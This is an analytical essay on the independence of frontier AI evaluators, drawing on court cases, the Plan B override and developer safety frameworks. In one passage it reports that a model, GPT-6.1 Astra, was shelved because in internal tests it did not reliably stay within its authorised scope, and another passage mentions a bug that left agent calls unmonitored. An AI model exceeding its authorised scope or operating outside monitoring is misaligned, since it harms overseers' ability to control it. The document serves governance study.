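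*Trump v. Slaughter* tested what was left of the first exception. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 without alleging misconduct. In September the Supreme Court allowed her removal to stand while it considered the case, and in December it heard argument on whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). The question matters a great deal to commissioners like Slaughter, whom a statute protects, but it currently makes little difference to the director of CAISI. Congress has never protected that post, so the president could remove its holder even under *Humphrey's Executor*.

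*Slaughter* would matter more if Congress wanted to create an independent AI evaluator. A five-member commission with the power to block models would look much like the bodies at issue in that case. The argument for independence would be stronger for a technical office inside NIST that only published its findings, because its director would be a subordinate who gave no binding orders.

*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) concerned a panel of medical experts whose recommendations determine which preventive treatments American insurers must cover without charge. By statute, the members and their recommendations must be independent and, as far as practicable, free of political pressure. The Supreme Court nonetheless held, by six votes to three, that the health secretary could dismiss members at will and review their recommendations before these became binding. The majority reasoned that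 people who can impose such duties on insurers must answer to someone accountable to the president. Writing "independent" into a statute on AI evaluation would therefore achieve little by itself, particularly if the evaluator's verdict had the legal force to stop a release.

### Complete independence in Europe

European law has gone much further for the authorities that enforce data protection. A 1995 EU directive required them to act "with complete independence". In Germany, state governments supervised the authorities that oversaw private companies, and could check whether the authorities' decisions were lawful. Germany argued that the authorities needed independence only from the companies.

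The Court of Justice rejected this in *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07), decided in March 2010. It held that the authorities had to be free of any outside influence, direct or indirect, including the state's. A government might favour a company that was economically important to the region, or want access to its data for tax collection or policing. The risk of interference was enough, and the Commission did not have to show that any German government had interfered. An authority that knew its supervisor's views might adopt them without being asked, which the judges called "prior compliance".

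This reasoning applies quite well to a government that tests AI models, buys them for its armed forces and wants the companies to build data centres. It also avoids the problem of proof that defeated Accardi, because it rests on the power to interfere rather than on proof of actual interference. Germany objected on democratic grounds, as it later did over energy regulators, and the Court gave a similar answer both times.

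In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court considered Hungary's decision to replace its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority and end the commissioner's six-year term more than two years early. The Court ruled that the threat of early removal could lead an official to obey the government, so a country had to respect the full term even when it reorganised the office. By that standard, Burnham could have moved UK AISI to another department but could not have used the move to replace a director whose term had not ended.

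The EU's AI Act uses a milder version of the same idea. Article 68 sets up a scientific panel of experts to advise the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The experts must be independent of AI developers and may "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" in their work for the panel. They can formally alert the AI Office that a model may pose a serious risk across the EU, and the Commission then decides what to do.

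The ban on instructions also covers the Commission. However, the Commission selects the experts and appoints them for renewable two-year terms, so experts who want a second term have a reason not to displease it. But panel members usually have other jobs, so losing the seat would hurt them much less than dismissal would hurt a full-time official, and they could resign in protest and still make a living.

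### The case for political control

People who want ministers or presidents to direct public evaluators have a strong case. Evaluators spend public money, and their choice of what to test affects who is protected. Time spent on biological weapons is taken from work on fraud or the sexual abuse of children, and technical skill cannot determine which matters more. Voters who disagree with the priorities need to be able to remove the person responsible, which they can do if that person is a prime minister but not if it is a chief scientist.

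Independence can also protect evaluators' mistakes from correction. The people qualified to test frontier models come from a small community, many of them have worked for the developers, and they may share assumptions that most of the public would reject. If they are complacent, or so alarmed that they call every new model dangerous, someone outside the group has to be able to correct them. Otherwise, a president could be blamed for a disaster despite having had no authority over the office that should have foreseen it. Burnham made a related point about the technology as a whole, saying its future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

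Government control also has practical advantages. A government can combine test results with secret intelligence, negotiate with other countries and restrict a model that its evaluators consider dangerous. If nobody in power regards an institute as their own, officials may not act on its reports, even excellent ones. UK AISI has the prime minister's attention, and the government's October 2026 budget gave it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The American centre had no permanent director and little money, and more distance from the White House would not obviously have helped it.

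These arguments justify political control over budgets, priorities and the decision about what to do with a dangerous model, but they are much weaker when applied to evaluators' findings. If a model completes a simulated attack in 30 per cent of attempts, a government that orders its evaluators to report 10 per cent misleads itself and its voters without making the model any less capable. It also undermines accountability, because voters cannot judge whether a president was right to allow a model if the president controls what they learn about its dangers.

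Many verdicts mix measurement with values. "The model completed 30 per cent of the attacks" is a measurement, but "the risk is unacceptable" also depends on how much danger people will tolerate in return for the benefits. Elected politicians have a better claim than evaluators to decide how much is tolerable. They could set a public threshold in advance, say 20 per cent, and evaluators would report whether the model exceeds it. A minister who then thought the threshold too strict could still allow the model without asking evaluators to change the measured result.

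## Overruling a verdict openly, and checking evaluators without instructing them

Leaders who are allowed to release a model despite an adverse verdict have less reason to tamper with the verdict. It matters a good deal whether they have to overrule it in public.

### Advising, blocking and overruling on the record

Suppose an evaluator concludes on a Friday that a model has crossed a threshold for cyberattacks, but the chief executive wants to release it on Monday, and each week of delay would cost $20 million.

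If the evaluator only advises, the chief executive can read the report, release the model and say nothing. The evaluator then faces fairly little pressure, since nobody needs to change a report they can ignore. The pressure grows if the evaluator may publish, and most of it is to change the report's wording.

If the evaluator can block the release, $20 million a week depends on its conclusion. People who want the launch may demand a retest, question the evaluator's competence or look for a replacement. The evaluator may also become more cautious about raising an alarm. An evaluator who sees a one-in-ten chance of serious danger can say so in an advisory report. One with the power to block has to turn that doubt into a yes or a no, and many people would hesitate to stop a launch over a danger that probably isn't there.

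The Challenger disaster is the clearest example of this. On the conference call the night before, a senior NASA engineer said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice not to launch but would not go against it. That gave the contractor something close to a veto, so the only way to launch was to get the advice reversed. Similarly, the Boeing employee whom a colleague pressed to sign off a 737 MAX could hold up its delivery. Neither case shows that an adviser without such power would have done better, and nobody seems to have made that comparison for AI evaluators. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be less willing to host evaluators who can take their findings to a government, which suggests that evaluators with stronger powers could lose access.

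The third arrangement lets the chief executive release the model on Monday, but only after signing a public statement that overrules the evaluator and gives reasons. The launch no longer depends on changing the verdict, though the evaluator still faces some pressure because a clean report is less embarrassing than an override. The evaluator is only an adviser if overruling it has no consequences for the chief executive. If the consequences are so severe that no leader would overrule it, the evaluator has a veto in practice and will face the same pressure as if it had a formal one.

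An evaluator's power to block is easiest to justify when the harm would be irreversible, because an embarrassing disclosure afterwards would not help the victims. But an evaluator with that power needs much better protection than one who only advises, including secure funding and a legal right to the evidence.

### The Plan B decision

In 2011, the US government publicly overruled an expert agency over a contraceptive pill, Plan B One-Step. The pill reduces the chance of pregnancy if taken within three days of unprotected sex, and women aged 17 and over could buy it without a prescription. That February its manufacturer, Teva, asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to remove the age limit. The agency's scientists concluded that adolescents could use the pill properly without a doctor's help, and the FDA commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, agreed.

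On 7 December Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, ordered Hamburg to refuse the application. Hamburg complied, but in *Statement from FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg, M.D. on Plan B One-Step* (2011) she also reported the order, published the scientists' conclusion and said she shared it. Sebelius explained in *A Statement by U.S. Department of Health and Human Services Secretary* that Teva's studies lacked data on some of the ages at which girls could buy the pill. She said that about 10 per cent of girls can bear children by the age of 11.1, and that the youngest girls who can do so think and behave differently from older adolescents.

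No cabinet member had publicly overruled the FDA before, according to a New York Times article that Judge Edward Korman quoted in *Tummino v. Hamburg*, the lawsuit over access to the pill. Because Sebelius did it openly, the FDA's own conclusion stayed on the record unchanged, and it was clear who had overruled it. President Obama defended the decision the next day. Fourteen senators wrote to Sebelius to ask for her rationale and the data behind it, according to the advocacy group SIECUS in *HHS Secretary Kathleen Sebelius Refuses to Remove Emergency Contraception Age Restrictions*.

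The secretary's 2011 order was public the day she gave it, but earlier interference had been much harder to expose. In December 2003 the FDA's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 to allow sales of the original Plan B without a prescription or age limit, but the agency didn't allow them until 2006, and then only to adults. Campaigners sued in 2005, and in 2009 Korman ruled that the FDA had given in to pressure from the Bush White House, which had worked through the commissioner's office.

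Openness did not change the outcome, however, and it did not last. Five days later the FDA rejected a petition from campaigners who wanted the same access to all pills of this type. Sebelius had given no order about the petition, but her reasoning made it practically impossible to grant. Korman (2013) pointed out in a second *Tummino v. Hamburg* ruling that the FDA nonetheless tried to make the refusal look like the result of its own review. In *Accardi* the Supreme Court had objected to much the same thing, a superior's decision issued under a subordinate's name.

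In April 2013 Korman went through Sebelius's reasons sentence by sentence:

- Teva's studies did lack data on the youngest girls, but the FDA had told the company it did not need a minimum number of participants aged 11 to 13.
- An FDA official had already explained that differences in maturity affect decisions about having sex, and have little to do with whether a girl can follow the label.
- Fewer than 200,000 eleven-year-olds in the country could become pregnant, and fewer than 3 per cent of girls under 13 were sexually active. Together those figures imply fewer than 6,000 girls, and Sebelius had named no harm that the pill would do them.

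The secretary had also given no reason to refuse the pill to girls of 13 to 16. When Korman asked about older adolescents, the government's lawyer replied that the commissioner could not answer because the secretary had made the decision.

The lawsuit revealed facts that Sebelius's statement had left out. The judge learned only from the campaigners' witnesses that the FDA had waived the data on younger girls. Their evidence also led him to a study that the FDA had considered but not mentioned when it refused the petition, which tested how well girls aged 12 to 17 understood a label. He also learned that the secretary had delegated her powers over such applications to the commissioner. He wrote that it was "hardly clear that the Secretary had the power to issue the order" (quoted in JURIST's *Increased Access to Emergency Contraception in Tummino is Good Policy*, 2013). He found the decisions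 arbitrary, capricious and unreasonable whether or not she had that power, and told the FDA to grant the petition within 30 days. In June, eighteen months after the override, the government agreed to make the one-pill version available to everyone and said it would withdraw its appeal.

Publishing reasons was therefore useful mainly because people could test them. The reason "The studies did not cover all ages" is less convincing once one knows that the regulator had excused the gap. A developer that overrules an evaluator should publish the evidence, or at least describe it, and let the evaluator reply.

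The Plan B override kept a product restricted, so a court could still correct it after eighteen months. A chief executive who overrules a warning will usually be releasing a model, and a court ruling that late could not undo a cyberattack. The chief executive would therefore have to publish the reasons before releasing the model, perhaps two weeks before. The reasons should also make clear whether the chief executive disputes the evidence or accepts it and is releasing the model for other reasons. Sebelius disputed the evidence, which the FDA's scientists knew far more about than she did. The law gave her little alternative, because on Korman's reading she could consider only whether buyers could use the drug safely and effectively. A chief executive has no such excuse, and could write: "I accept that the model is over the threshold. I am releasing it to these customers because they need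 it to repair their systems."

### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's internal system is closest to the advisory arrangement, since its leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For "Critical" capabilities, the promise also covers development. The person who judges whether the risks are small enough therefore has more power than the one who judges whether a model has crossed the threshold.

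OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, for example, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The verdict did not prevent OpenAI from releasing the model, but it did set conditions for the release, which included stronger safeguards. The framework is designed to work this way.

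The company made the opposite decision about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, names GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. As far as is publicly known, no regulator or outside evaluator had the power to force the decision. This is good evidence that leaders will sometimes act on bad news from their own testers even when they could ignore it.

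The public does not know how often the model exceeded its limits, how serious the cases were or who made the decision. It also does not know whether the advisory group recommended holding the model back, or whether the leadership went further than the group asked. These gaps will matter more if OpenAI eventually releases the model, because without the original results and the standard it failed to meet, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the company fixed the model or relaxed the standard.

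OpenAI's own procedures are also changing. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August the company was preparing another version. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). In its November post, OpenAI wrote that the advisory group "may" review its decisions about whether a model's protections are adequate. If that review is optional, managers could avoid an adverse recommendation by not asking for a review.

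At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the thresholds and, with the chief executive, judges the risk reports, and so helps make both the verdict and the decision. An officer who wanted to release a borderline model could interpret the threshold favourably and would not need to overrule anyone. A rule that leaders must record their overrides therefore works only if someone else is responsible for the verdict.

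### Where an unheeded warning can go

An outside evaluator may find a serious fault that the developer then does not fix. METR's public report on its pilot at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for such cases, though in practice Anthropic responded quickly, taking less than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left some AI agents' calls to other agents unmonitored. Charnock and colleagues propose three steps for cases in which a developer does not act voluntarily.

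The evaluator would first report to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be formally accountable for the response. This takes few resources and gets the warning beyond the team being assessed. But the officer may have reasons to play down the warning, or too little authority to insist on an expensive remedy.

Serious or unresolved concerns would then go to the board or another oversight body. The researchers suggest OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Either could help only if it is independent of management and can compel action.

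In exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety or a possible breach of the law, the evaluator would send a largely unredacted report to a government body. The government may be able to investigate and order a remedy even if the developer disputes the finding. Because this step could discourage developers from taking part, Charnock and colleagues treat it as an extension to their starting recommendations. They would also protect individual evaluators who report serious dangers to the authorities when the agreed route fails.

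They leave open what should trigger each step, which could be the hardest part. An evaluator who has to decide whether to bypass an officer risks a quarrel with the host company. A contractual deadline would help. If every serious finding went to the board after 30 days without a fix, nobody would have to make an accusation. Evaluators would also need a way to learn what happened after they left, since someone on a three-week visit may not discover that a fault remains until the next visit.

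Charnock and colleagues also want developers to publish which recommendations they accept, when they will carry them out and why they decline the rest. Developers would then have to record their overrides on small matters as well as launches. For example, a developer that rejected a new monitor as too slow would have to say so, and an evaluator still on site could check the claim for its next quarterly report.

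### When the evaluator is wrong

Independence can protect a bad verdict as effectively as a good one. Evaluators from the same small community may also share blind spots. METR's chief executive used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and UK AISI's chief technology officer once led OpenAI's governance team. Someone else must be able to correct evaluators if developers and ministers may not.

Replication is the most direct check. A second team repeats the tests, or studies the same evidence without knowing the first team's conclusion, and both teams publish their results. This works much better if the teams think differently. Suppose two evaluators each wrongly clear 10 per cent of dangerous models. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both clear only 1 per cent of dangerous models. If half of each team's mistakes come from a shared assumption, they will both clear about 5 per cent. A second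 evaluator from the same small circle may therefore add less reassurance than a less accurate one from outside it.

Peer reviewers can find errors before publication, provided the evaluator is free to reject their advice. Developers could commission reviews of finished reports, which would not interfere with pending cases, just as the peer review in *Nash* did not. Evaluators could also publish dissents. If one member of a team of six thinks the risk is higher than the report concludes, readers would learn more from a signed page explaining why than from a compromise sentence that all six can accept. Developers might quote a convenient dissent out of context, but readers could check it against the main report.

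Brundage and colleagues suggest stating the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdrawing the finding when an important assumption stops being true. If a verdict assumes that an AI agent has no internet access, it lapses when the developer connects the agent. Nobody has to persuade the evaluator to change its verdict, and the developer cannot keep citing a report about a system it no longer runs.

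Other checks apply to the evaluating organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with different levels and specialties, so that a team could qualify to assess biological risk without being expert in cybersecurity. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created. The act requires the board to inspect a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Inspectors examine the firm's methods and a selection of its audits. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies, but it does not write a replacement opinion on a company's accounts.

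The AI body would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, while the government would give final approval to its standards. The body would not change individual verdicts, but its inspections could still influence them. If inspectors examined only evaluators who had delayed a launch, the others would learn to avoid delaying one. Choosing reports at random, and including plenty of reassuring ones, would reduce that risk. The inspectors could also come under political pressure. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the accounting board's members could not have strong protection against dismissal by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which appoints them.

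### Whether evaluation mainly lends developers legitimacy

Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction think evaluation does more harm than good. They say that even if an evaluator identifies a dangerous model, in most places no law stops its developer from releasing it. They add that the developer can advertise that outsiders tested its models, and that talented people spend their careers on tests when they could be campaigning for binding limits.

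Their more fundamental objection is about the burden of proof. Evaluation tends to assume that a developer may proceed unless somebody demonstrates a danger. The critics think a company that might cause a catastrophe should have to show that it will not. Before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers likewise had to show that launching was unsafe, rather than that it was safe.

Evaluators and their defenders reply that a law requiring tests is easier to pass and enforce if people already know how to run them. The FDA acquired its powers gradually. Congress required drug companies to show that new drugs were safe in 1938 and that they worked in 1962. Both laws followed disasters and strengthened an existing agency. Laws on AI have begun to appear. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit whether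 they comply with the law. In the meantime, evaluators have found faults that developers then fixed.

Evaluators have also been fairly frank about their limits. METR told readers not to treat its test of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust oversight, and UK AISI says it does not aim to designate any system as safe. But few people who hear that a model "underwent independent testing" will read the caveats. Charnock and colleagues concede that announcing a review without its findings could give the public a false sense of security.

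The critics are probably right about announcements of that kind, and about reports that a developer can block. Their case is weaker against a report that describes serious faults, because such a report gives campaigners evidence they could not have obtained themselves. It is hard to know whether evaluators draw effort away from new laws, because nobody can observe what the same people would otherwise have achieved.

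Evaluators could address the objection about the burden of proof without waiting for legislation. They could ask whether the developer has produced good evidence that the risk is low, not only whether they found a danger themselves. An evaluator who found nothing alarming after four days with a new model might still have to conclude that the developer has not produced such evidence.
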